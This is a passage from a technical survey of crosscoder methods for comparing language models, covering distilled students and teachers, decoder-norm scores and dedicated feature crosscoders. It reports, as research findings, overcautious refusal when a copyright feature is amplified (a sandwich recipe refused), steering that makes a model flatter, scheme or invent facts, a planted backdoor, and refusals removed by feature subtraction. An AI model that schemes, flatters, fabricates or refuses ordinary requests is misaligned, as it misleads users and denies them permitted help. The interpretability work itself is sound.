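All of this work uses images, captions and their embeddings. For activations from the middle of language models, the closest test is by Kim and colleagues, whose encoders map to a dense shared space instead of a sparse code. Each encoder reads only one model. The encoders are trained so that each code can reconstruct the activations of its own model and the others, and a contrastive loss pulls codes of the same text together and pushes codes of different texts apart. Given one model's code for a text, the nearest of 3,600 codes from another model belonged to the same text at least 99.8% of the time. On nine sets of closely related texts, such as refusals or toxic remarks, the match rate was 64% to 79%.

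Kim and colleagues had screened these models beforehand by fitting a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and keeping the model only if the map picked the matching text out of 4,096 more than half the time. Every candidate scored either above 90% or below 5%. So independently trained language models can share an interface that reads each model on its own, but the linear map fails almost completely for some pairs. The screen takes little compute, and one could run it on a student and its teacher before training any dictionary.

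### The swap readout

Joint encoding remains the usual choice for comparing language models, so Yu and colleagues looked for a way to read one checkpoint of a student through a crosscoder that had already been trained jointly. Label the slots of their three-model crosscoder $B$ for the student before distillation, $O$ for the student after it and $T$ for the teacher. The encoder's total is then

$$a = W_B h_B + W_O h_O + W_T h_T + b,$$

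and a feature fires if its entry in $a$ exceeds a threshold. To find out which features the student used before distillation, it seems natural to fill slot $B$ and set slot $O$ to zero. That turns out to be unreliable, and a change of variables explains why. Let

$$S = W_B + W_O, \qquad N = \tfrac12 (W_B - W_O), \qquad m = \tfrac12(h_B + h_O), \qquad \delta = h_B - h_O .$$

($S$ now stands for this matrix and no longer for the student.) Multiplying out gives exactly

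$$W_B h_B + W_O h_O = S\,m + N\,\delta .$$

So $S$ acts on the average of the two students' activations and $N$ only on their difference. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$, the gradient on $S$ is the average of $g\,m^\top$ and the gradient on $N$ is the average of $g\,\delta^\top$. In the crosscoders of Yu and colleagues, $\delta$ was only 7% to 12% as long as $m$, so training has little effect on $N$. In terms of the original matrices, $h_B$ and $h_O$ are nearly the same, so $W_B$ and $W_O$ receive nearly the same update at every step and keep most of the random difference they started with.

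With random starting weights, $N$ is about half as large as $S$. After training, $N/S$ was 0.52 to 0.61. For a typical feature, the two students' encoder directions were roughly at right angles or pointed slightly away from each other, although the activations they were applied to were almost identical.

Joint encoding hides the problem, because $N$ multiplies only the small difference $\delta$, and $N\delta$ came to 4% to 6% of $Sm$. But filling one slot alone gives

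$$W_B h_B = \tfrac12 S h_B + N h_B ,$$

in which $N$ acts on the whole activation. The term in $N$ was then 1.04 to 1.29 times as large as the term that training had determined.

For example, suppose a feature has a single input, with encoder weights of 3 for $B$ and −1 for $O$, so that $S = 2$ and $N = 2$. If the students' activations are 1.0 and 1.1, the joint total is $3 - 1.1 = 1.9$. When each student is encoded through its own slot alone, the scores are 3.0 and −1.1, which makes it look as if distillation had reversed the feature.

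The swap readout puts the activation of one checkpoint $s$ into both student slots and leaves the teacher's activation in place:

$$a_s(x) = W_B \bar h_s(x) + W_O \bar h_s(x) + W_T h_T(x) + b = S\,\bar h_s(x) + c(x),$$

where $c(x) = W_T h_T(x) + b$. The matrix $N$ has dropped out. In the example the two students now score 2.0 and 2.2. The bar means that Yu and colleagues rescale each checkpoint to the average norm of the original student. Otherwise a general growth of the activations would push features over their fixed thresholds.

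No other weighting of the slots would do. If one multiplies the slots by $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the student's part becomes

$$\lambda W_B + \mu W_O = \tfrac{\lambda+\mu}{2}\,S + (\lambda - \mu)\,N .$$

Removing $N$ requires $\lambda = \mu$, and agreeing with joint encoding when the two students coincide requires $\lambda + \mu = 2$, so both coefficients are 1.

For two checkpoints $s$ and $s'$ on the same token, the teacher's part cancels as well:

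$$a_{s'}(x) - a_s(x) = S\,\big(\bar h_{s'}(x) - \bar h_s(x)\big).$$

A feature can therefore start or stop firing only because the student's own activation has moved along the feature's encoder direction. Yu and colleagues counted these events over three million tokens and found that distillation only slightly changed how often most features fire.

In a reconstruction test, the crosscoders explained as much of the variance in each student's activations with the swap readout as with joint encoding, to within 0.1 percentage points. The readout also worked on checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on. In the Qwen3 pair, the crosscoder explained 75.6% of the variance for a student that had first been trained on the teacher's solutions, compared with 75.5% for the original student.

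The choice of readout strongly affects which features are active. Yu and colleagues compared the features active under the own-slot readout with those active under the swap readout. The number active under both, divided by the number active under at least one, was 0.27 to 0.34. If each readout gave 50 active features, a ratio of 0.3 would mean that about 23 were active under both.

### What still depends on the teacher

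The teacher's term $c(x)$ cancels from the change between two checkpoints, but it remains in the code of each one. Suppose a feature fires when the teacher's term and the student's contribution sum to more than 1. If the teacher's term is 0.9 on a token, a student contribution of 0.2 is enough. If the term is −0.5, the student has to contribute more than 1.5. So whether the student "uses" the feature on a token depends partly on the teacher, as does the feature's firing rate.

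The variance explained in the reconstruction check also includes the teacher's contribution, as in joint encoding, so it shows that the readout is faithful to the crosscoder but not that the student could have produced the code alone. The teacher also affects which changes in the student are visible, because a small change in the student's activations turns a feature on or off only on tokens where the total from both models is already near the threshold.

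The teacher's own activations are harder to read. Yu and colleagues could put the activation of one teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, into all three slots because it is a further-trained version of the student with the same width. A wider teacher's activation doesn't fit into the student's slots, and an unrelated model of equal width wouldn't share the student's coordinates.

A crosscoder with only one student slot has no matrix $N$. One can put successive checkpoints of the student into that slot and compare them directly, again with the teacher's activation fixed, but the baseline from the teacher remains.

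### Reading a student alone

The designs differ in how much they can establish about a student without its teacher.

| Design | What determines the student's code | What it can establish about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Joint encoding | Student and teacher together | That its activations vary with the features, but not that it could switch them on |
| Swap readout | The student, plus a fixed amount from the teacher on each token | Which features a change in the student switches on or off |
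| SPARC | The student for the strengths, all models for the choice of features | How strongly it expresses features that all models chose together |
| Gated autoencoder of Zhu and Luo | The student | Which features its own activation switches on |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | The student | Which features it switches on, and how much of the teacher they rebuild |

Per-model encoding shows most directly which model's activations determine the code, but it changes the dictionary. A feature that only the teacher has lowers the error only when the code comes from the teacher, so learning it reduces the total training error less than it would under joint encoding. Someone looking for features the student failed to acquire could therefore miss it.

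It may be better to keep the jointly trained dictionary and train a second encoder afterwards. With the decoders fixed, this encoder would learn to reproduce the joint code from the student's activations alone, and would then be tested on new tokens. Setting the teacher's activations to zero in the original encoder's input is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret because that encoder may have relied on the teacher for a feature it could have detected equally well from the student. The test has to compare the codes feature by feature, because the student-only encoder might reconstruct the student's activations just as well using other features from the dictionary, and the total variance explained would not reveal the substitution.

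## Telling shared features from features of one model

Researchers usually decide which features a student and its teacher share by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions. A feature whose direction has length 1 in the teacher and 0.1 in the student always adds ten times as much to the teacher's reconstructed activation as to the student's.

The relative decoder norm turns this comparison into a share. For feature $j$ it is

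$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_{Tj} \rVert_2}{\lVert d_{Sj} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_{Tj} \rVert_2},$$

which is near 1 for a feature of the teacher alone, near 0 for one of the student alone, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. In the example it is $1/1.1 = 0.91$. Minder and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues use a variant,

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{Tj} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_{Sj} \rVert_2}{\max(\lVert d_{Sj} \rVert_2, \lVert d_{Tj} \rVert_2)}\right),$$

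which has the same end points and the same middle but differs in between. If the student's direction is $r$ times as long as the teacher's, with $r$ below 1, then $R = 1/(1+r)$ and $\Delta = 1 - r/2$. Converting the published cut-offs to $r$ shows how much they differ.

| Study | Cut-off for a feature of one model | Longest direction allowed in the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ above 0.95 | 5% of the longer one |
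| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ above 0.9 | 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, toy model | $R$ above 0.8 | 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ above 0.7 | 60% |

The cut-off matters little when features fall into separate groups, as they did when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with its fine-tuned version. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared base models with their further-trained versions and instead found a single peak at 0.5, with the number of features falling roughly exponentially towards both ends. With that kind of distribution, the count of model-specific features depends heavily on the cut-off.

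### Correcting for width

Shi and colleagues measure a direction by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. For crosscoders with three models they define a model attribution score, which is each model's share of the summed norms. All their models had the same width within a comparison. Yu and colleagues adapted the score to models of different width by dividing each norm by the square root of the width $n_m$:

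$$\mathrm{MAS}(m,j) = \frac{\lVert d_{mj} \rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'} \lVert d_{m'j} \rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_{m'}}}.$$

A direction of length 1 spread evenly over $n$ coordinates has entries of size $1/\sqrt n$, so its L1 norm is $n \times 1/\sqrt n = \sqrt n$. That is 39.2 for the 1,536-wide student and 59.9 for the 3,584-wide teacher. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ makes both norms 1. Without this correction, the teacher would account for $59.9/(39.2+59.9) = 60\%$ of a feature that both models share equally, instead of half. In a crosscoder with two students and one teacher, it would account for 43% instead of a third.

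The correction is exact only if the two directions are equally spread out across their coordinates. Suppose the teacher's direction still has length 1 but is spread evenly over only 36 of its 3,584 coordinates. Its L1 norm is then 6, or 0.10 after the correction, and the teacher's share falls to 9%, so the feature would look specific to the student. Some features may well have concentrated directions, since a few coordinates carry very large values in many transformers.

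The ordinary length in $R_j$ doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the width or on how a direction is spread over coordinates, provided the researcher has scaled both models' activations to the same overall size. If the researcher instead scaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, the teacher's activations would be 1.53 times as long as the student's, and the 60% would reappear.

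Yu and colleagues treat a model as dominating a feature when its score exceeds 0.5. In a crosscoder with a teacher and two nearly identical students, the teacher's score exceeds 0.5 only if its direction is longer than the two student directions combined. A feature that the students have and the teacher lacks would give each student a score of about 0.5, so neither would clearly dominate it. Finding features missing from the teacher therefore requires adding the two student scores.

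### How an L1 penalty makes shared features look specific

A short decoder direction doesn't always mean that the model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can wrongly shorten a direction.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature, when active, really contributes a vector of length $c_m$ to model $m$, and the dictionary adds one of length $u_m$ in the same direction. Leaving other features aside, the loss on that token is

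$$\sum_m (c_m - u_m)^2 + \lambda \sum_m u_m,$$

and the best choice is $u_m = c_m - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a teacher contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.7 and a student contribution of 0.3 shrinks to nothing. The true relative norm is 0.77, but the crosscoder reports 1.

The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when different features reconstruct the same concept in the two models. In the simplest case, one feature writes only to the student and another only to the teacher, and both fire on the same tokens. The penalty adds up decoder lengths, so it is the same for these two features as for one shared feature, and the loss does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in their crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

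To detect both errors they developed latent scaling. It takes a feature that seems to belong to the chat model and finds the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(x) \rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\, \langle d_j^{\text{chat}}, h_{\text{base}}(x)\rangle}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2 \sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

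The fitted strength of a feature in the base model, divided by its fitted strength in the chat model, is near 0 if the feature is chat-specific and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Repeating the fit on two parts of the activation distinguishes the two errors that can make a shared feature look chat-specific. The feature's base direction has shrunk if the feature appears in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while other features are representing it if it appears in the reconstructed part.

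In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features looked chat-specific by decoder length, but most of them failed one of these tests. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active features, most passed. Decoder length also predicted which features mattered for behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. To test this, Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. On the early tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%.

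There is a simple reason why BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage. Without a penalty on length, training stops changing a decoder direction only when

$$\sum_x z_j(x)\,\big(h_m(x) - \hat h_m(x)\big) = 0,$$

apart from the small effect that the direction's length has on which features are selected. The unexplained part of model $m$'s activation then contains nothing that a longer direction for feature $j$ could fix. Under the L1 rule the sum doesn't vanish, because the penalty pulls against it. This argument holds at any width, which is a good reason to use BatchTopK for a student and a larger teacher.

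Latent scaling itself can't be used there. It fits one model's direction to the other model's activations, so the two need the same width and the same coordinates. One could instead fit a new direction in the student's own space,

$$v_j = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\, h_S(x)}{\sum_x z_j(x)^2},$$

with $h_S$ centred, and measure how much of the student's variance $z_j v_j$ explains on new tokens. This would expose a supposedly teacher-only feature for which other student features are standing in. It would also respond to anything that merely tends to occur on the same tokens, so the result needs comparing with that of other features that fire about as often.

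### Why the joint loss favours shared features

The opposite error is also common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain it by comparing the penalty a feature adds with the error it removes. Under the L1 rule, a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one because it has two decoder directions, but it also reduces the error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the net gain is twice that of an exclusive feature. When a dictionary is too small to represent everything in the two models, most of its features will therefore represent what the models share.

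Exclusive features can keep a place in the crosscoder's dictionary by representing more than one thing. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in apparently unrelated contexts. In their tests on synthetic data, exclusive and shared features fired equally often when a dictionary of 4,096 features had to represent 450 true ones, but exclusive features fired more often when 1,024 features had to represent 700. Real models are closer to the second case, since no dictionary so far comes close to capturing all their features.

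BatchTopK, which is used to reduce false differences between models, probably makes this bias worse and real differences harder to find. A shared feature takes up one slot on a token, as an exclusive feature does, but reduces the reconstruction error of both models. BatchTopK also ranks features by a score that is half as large for an exclusive feature as for a shared one, if they have the same activation and the exclusive feature has the same decoder norm in its own model as the shared one has in each.

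In the standard BatchTopK crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, practically no feature belonged to one model alone, which fits this account. Even among the 500 features weighted most strongly towards Llama, the decoder direction for Qwen was on average about an eighth as long as the one for Llama. For the 500 features weighted most strongly towards Qwen, the direction for Llama was on average about a fifth as long as the one for Qwen.

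### Reserving features for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken fixes the assignment before training. It divides the dictionary into three sets: $I_A$ for model A only, $I_B$ for model B only, and $I_S$ for both. Each model can write to and read from only its own set and the shared one, so

$$\hat h_A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i\, d_i^B,$$

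and training minimises

$$\lVert h_A - \hat h_A \rVert_2^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat h_B \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term revives features that have stopped firing.

In a standard crosscoder, the error in model B changes with the strength of every feature at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} \lVert h_B - \hat h_B \rVert_2^2 = -2\,\langle h_B - \hat h_B,\; d_i^B \rangle .$$

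Training therefore adjusts even a feature that mostly belongs to model A to help reconstruct B. For a feature in $I_A$, this derivative is exactly zero because $z_i$ doesn't appear in $\hat h_B$, so the feature gets no training signal from model B and can't become shared. Another benefit is that its strength depends only on model A's activations, so a student-only feature couldn't rely on information from the teacher, unlike features in a jointly encoded dictionary.

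The design has two drawbacks. The researcher decides how many exclusive features there are, so their number is no longer a finding about the models. The two reserved sets can also each learn the same concept, which would be latent decoupling again. The only thing discouraging this is that the two copies count as two active features on a token, where one shared feature would count as one.

### A test with known answers

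Nobody knows which features of real models are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first built a synthetic pair of models. They drew 2,048 concepts as random unit vectors in 256 dimensions, gave each model 51 of its own, and had both share the other 1,946. Each activation was a weighted sum of a few concepts plus a little noise. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's concept vectors. Both models had the same width, so the test covers models with unrelated coordinates but not models of different widths.

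A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine between its direction and the concept's vector exceeded 0.8. Over five random seeds, the dedicated design recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts. In every design, the exclusive concepts appeared later in training than the shared ones, as one would expect if the loss favours sharing, but reserving features shortened the delay.

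The dedicated design also usually produced more false positives. Some reserved features held shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where a missed difference is worse than a false alarm. That depends on having an easy way to filter out false alarms. The tradeoff is worse for someone who wants to know how much a student shares with its teacher, because false positives inflate the difference.

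### Llama and Qwen

For the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, both designs had 131,072 features, with 200 active per token. The dedicated design reserved about 6,554 features (5%) for each model.

| | Standard | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Features that stopped firing | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy in matching descriptions to texts | 87.77% | 87.78% |

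Reserving a tenth of the dictionary did not worsen reconstruction, so variance explained does not distinguish the two designs, even though they assign features to models quite differently.

Before looking for differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared features really corresponded. They took three steering vectors found in Llama without a crosscoder, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and translated them into Qwen's space. For a vector $v^A$ they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine $w_i$ with it, and averaged the Qwen directions of the same features:

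$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original. Every cosine here compares two vectors in Llama's own space, so the method would work equally well for a 1,536-wide student and a 3,584-wide teacher.

The best matches were weak, at 0.38 for the sycophantic vector, 0.35 for the evil one and 0.26 for the hallucinating one. Still, the expected best match among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.07. When steered with the translated vectors, Qwen flattered, schemed or made up Nobel Prize winners, much as Llama did. This is good evidence that at least some shared features mean the same thing in both models. It would be stronger with a control using ten randomly chosen features, and it is only weak evidence about the remaining 118,000 or so shared features.

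#### The exclusivity score

To check the exclusive features without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate map from one model's activations to the other's, $T(h) = Wh + b$. They used it to translate a feature's direction, then steered one model with the original and the other with the translation. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the outputs from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all. They used open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and left out features with no clear steering effect in their own model.

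The sample, taken before this filtering, had 500 features per category from each design. The reserved features' scores clustered at 5, while the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features had a second peak at 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs. Reserving features therefore did produce more features that were hard to translate.

A translation can fail for several reasons, however. In the paper's example of a score of 5, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe island resorts, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely represents islands somehow, but the map may be inaccurate for rare features, because it minimises the average error over all activations and rare features contribute little to that average. A random sample of features with perfect scores includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter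 weather, and Qwen features for leap years and the web framework Django.

The formula for the translation may add to the problem. Steering adds $\alpha d$ to an activation, and under the map this becomes

$$T(h + \alpha d) - T(h) = \alpha W d,$$

in which the constant $b$ cancels. But the appendix gives the translated direction as $Wd + b$. If the code follows this formula, every translated direction contains the same unrelated vector, which could make shared features fail to transfer.

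### What the reserved features contained

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's reserved set. Qwen normally declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it discussed them when the feature's direction was subtracted and produced propaganda when the direction was added. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's reserved set contained a feature for American exceptionalism. The party-alignment and American exceptionalism features had almost no effect when translated into the other model.

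In the comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature. GPT-OSS had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The ChatGPT feature worked reliably only at strengths that also damaged the model's coherence. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse a request for a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the lyrics and passages it then produced. The copyright feature is the best example of the method finding something nobody was looking for, since earlier work had suggested looking for the political features.

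These are a few of many thousands of cases. The table shows how many features in each reserved set still fired after training, how many had a description that let Claude recognise matching texts, and how many Claude then flagged as possibly relevant to safety.

| Reserved for | Still firing | Interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
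| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken present eight of the 1,063 flagged features as clear cases. They state that most features in the reserved sets mark no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. Many concepts appeared in both sets of a pair, including hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules, although the models refused such requests in similar ways. The two models may implement the same behaviour differently, or the crosscoder may have failed to align their features. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention both possibilities, but their data don't distinguish between them.

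The Communist Party feature is "exclusive" to Qwen in the sense that Llama has no single direction corresponding to it. Llama may still encode information about the party's positions.

#### Variation between training runs

Some findings depended on the random seed and on the size of the reserved sets. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three runs that reserved 5% for each model, and in four of five runs when one run with 1% and one with 3% are included. The paper reports these two figures in different places.

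| Feature | Standard, 1 run | Dedicated, 1% | Dedicated, 3% | Dedicated, 5% | All dedicated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

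Five other political features each appeared in only one dedicated run, so a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

The standard design compares better when more of its features are inspected. In its single run, the Communist Party feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, someone who inspected only as many features as the 1% design reserves, about 1,310, would have missed it. Inspecting as many as the 5% design reserves would have been enough to find it, along with a Llama feature for partisan political language at rank 6,063.

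### A dense model against a mixture of experts

Chaudhari and colleagues had the same problem when they compared an ordinary, or "dense", transformer with a mixture of experts. They trained both five-layer models from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories in a children's style. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared because their decoder directions had similar lengths in both models, but the cosine between the two directions was close to zero. They concluded that the standard method overstates what such models have in common.

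As a remedy, they used an idea from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each of these features has one decoder direction for both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The shared features fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves the rest of the dictionary freer to describe differences. In comparisons of models with their own fine-tunes, this made the exclusive features less dense and easier to interpret. For a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor's trigger or the hostile phrase it set off.

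For the two independently trained models, a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 led to too many active features and poor reconstruction, so Chaudhari and colleagues needed a ratio of about 0.7. With this ratio and BatchTopK, the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and gave the following counts.

| Features | $\Delta$ | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
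| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense model only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The counts use the loosest cut-off in the first table, and the distribution had no gaps that would justify it. A feature counts as "dense only" even if its direction in the mixture of experts is 60% as long as in the dense model. The imbalance between 910 and 3,226 is large enough to be interesting. The paper takes it as a sign that the mixture of experts has fewer and more specialised features, but that model's exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's fired less often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found frequent firing in exclusive features that mixed several meanings, so it hardly suggests specialisation.

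### Why a low cosine doesn't show that a feature is unshared

The inference from near-zero cosines works for a model and its own fine-tune because their coordinates correspond. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the cosines of shared features peaked near 1 for such a pair. A low cosine suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model uses the feature.

Two models trained from separate starts have no such correspondence. In the most favourable case, model B is a copy of model A with its residual stream rotated by a random $R$, so the two share every feature. But each direction in B is $d^B = R\,d^A$, and its cosine with $d^A$ is that of two random vectors, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.026 at a width of 1,536. The near-zero cosines that Chaudhari and colleagues took as a warning would therefore appear whether or not the features were shared. The standard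 crosscoder may well have overstated the overlap, since the joint loss pushes in that direction, but these cosines are not evidence of it.

The cosine is undefined when the two models have different widths, as most student and teacher pairs do. Of the teachers Yu and colleagues used for their 1.5B student, only JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B allows the comparison.

*Steering Without Breaking* compares decoder directions from models that don't share coordinates by multiplying each direction by its model's unembedding matrix, which converts activations into scores for the possible next tokens. This gives one score per token, and the paper compares the scores for the roughly 42,000 tokens that the two vocabularies share. A student and teacher with the same tokenizer could use the whole vocabulary. However, the method captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, and a feature in a middle layer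 may act mainly through the layers above it. For two models that both have a width of 768, the paper compares decoder directions directly, which has the rotation problem unless the models' coordinates happen to correspond.

Another option is to compare the angles between features within each model. If two features have a cosine of 0.6 in the teacher, the same two can be checked for a similar cosine in the student. This works for models of different widths, and rotating either model's activation space doesn't change the cosines. Agreement over many pairs would show that the two models arrange their shared features alike, although a feature could be shared without having the same neighbours in both.

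### What this means for tied decoders

The same reasoning casts doubt on designated shared features for independently trained models, since they force one direction on both. Suppose a shared feature really has the unit direction $a$ in one model and $b$ in the other, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The best single direction is the average, $(a+b)/2$, and the squared error that remains is

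$$\left\lVert a - \tfrac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert b - \tfrac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 = 1 - \cos\theta,$$

out of a total of 2. For a model and its fine-tune, $\cos\theta$ is near 1 and almost nothing is lost. For unrelated coordinates, $\cos\theta$ is near 0 and half the total remains, which is no better than a feature that serves one model and ignores the other.

This gives a simpler explanation for the penalty ratio of 0.7 than the one Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, which is that models that differ more need a stronger penalty on the shared features. If tied features describe both models badly, a low penalty lets many of them fire to little effect, and a ratio closer to 1 limits this. Badly fitting tied features may also explain why some of the other shared features had a cosine close to −1, which chance would almost never produce, while the tied features had a cosine of 1.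 Adding a tied feature with direction $d$ in both models to a feature with $d$ in one and $-d$ in the other gives $2d$ in the first model and nothing in the second. Some features may therefore have served only to cancel a tied direction in a model where it didn't belong.

In Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy comparison, dedicated features also beat the tied-decoder baseline. The tied features were bound to do badly because they had applied a random map to model B's concepts. The result doesn't show how tied decoders would compare with dedicated features on a model and its fine-tune.

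Two decoder vectors can't literally be tied when the models have different widths. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention a weaker version that ties only the lengths of the two vectors and lets each point anywhere in its own space. This would work for the student and teacher in the running example once their activations have the same scale. A feature tied this way has a relative norm of 0.5 by construction, so we can't tell from its decoder lengths whether the two models share it.

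## What goes wrong when no layers correspond

Every score for shared and model-specific features compares one student layer with one teacher layer. If those layers are at different stages of processing, even a well-trained crosscoder can produce misleading scores. A feature that seems to belong only to the teacher may be a concept that the student computes at another relative depth. The student may instead have compressed several teacher layers into one, so that no single teacher layer has the same features as the student's. Or the student may never represent the concept, at least not as a direction that a linear decoder can use.

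A crosscoder trained on one pair of layers can't distinguish a student that computes a concept at a later layer from one that never computes it. Suppose two students have identical activations at layer 14 on every token, but one computes the concept at layer 17 and the other never does. A crosscoder that reads layer 14 gets the same data from both, so it learns the same dictionary and gives the feature the same score. More text or a larger dictionary wouldn't help, because the students differ in layers that the crosscoder doesn't read.

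### A concept that appears three blocks late

Yu and colleagues compared a 28-layer Qwen3 student and 36-layer teacher at half depth, using block 14 of the student and block 18 of the teacher, counting from 0. If a concept became readable at block 17 of the student and block 16 of the teacher, and stayed readable in both from there on, it would be readable in the teacher's activations at the compared blocks but not in the student's. The feature would have a long decoder vector in the teacher and a short one or none in the student. A researcher would therefore label it teacher-specific, even though the concept becomes readable in the student three blocks later.

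The label changes as the pair moves through the two models. The table covers all 28 pairs that match by relative depth.

| Student block | Teacher block | What the crosscoder finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 0 to 14 | No such feature |
| 12 to 16 | 16 to 21 | A teacher-specific feature |
| 17 to 27 | 22 to 35 | A shared feature |

Only five of the 28 pairs give the wrong label, but the usual middle pair is one of them.

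Trying other teacher layers would not correct the mistake. With the student fixed at block 14, the feature is missing from the dictionary for teacher blocks 0 to 15 and appears teacher-specific for blocks 16 to 35. A concept that the student never learned would give the same result. Finding a late concept requires varying the student's layer, whereas varying the teacher's layer helps with features that seem student-specific.

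The example assumes that the concept stays in the residual stream, which isn't guaranteed. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. For much of the first half of the model the cosine was negative, which they read as layers erasing earlier features. Around the middle it turned positive, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. (They caution that superposition complicates this reading.)

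Suppose a concept is present only from block 16 to block 20 in the teacher and from block 17 to block 19 in the student. Pairing student block 14 with teacher block 18 makes the concept look teacher-specific, because the student hasn't formed it yet. Pairing student block 17 with teacher block 22 makes it look student-specific, because the teacher has already erased it. No pair matched by relative depth shows the concept as shared.

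### Several teacher layers in one student layer

Compression causes different errors. Suppose a question requires the model to identify a country and then recall its capital. The teacher represents the country at blocks 14 to 17, but has erased it by block 18, where it starts to represent the capital. The student does both steps sooner and represents both concepts at block 14. If student block 14 is paired with teacher block 18, the capital is a shared feature and the country looks specific to the student. Pairing it with teacher block 16 reverses the two. No teacher layer represents both concepts, so at least one will look specific to the student whichever teacher layer is used.

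A student that compresses the steps further may have no country feature at any block's output. It could compute the country in a block's attention step, then use and erase it in the feed-forward step that follows. A crosscoder that also read the residual stream between the two steps could detect the feature there. Alternatively, the student could have memorised the answer without computing the country, in which case the teacher's feature has no counterpart in the student.

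There is some evidence for compression, since Wolfram and Schein found that the long middle of an 80-layer model resembled only a few layers of a 32-layer one. But their measure compares whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the shallow model has all the intermediate features in those few layers or leaves some out.

### Concepts without a direction of their own

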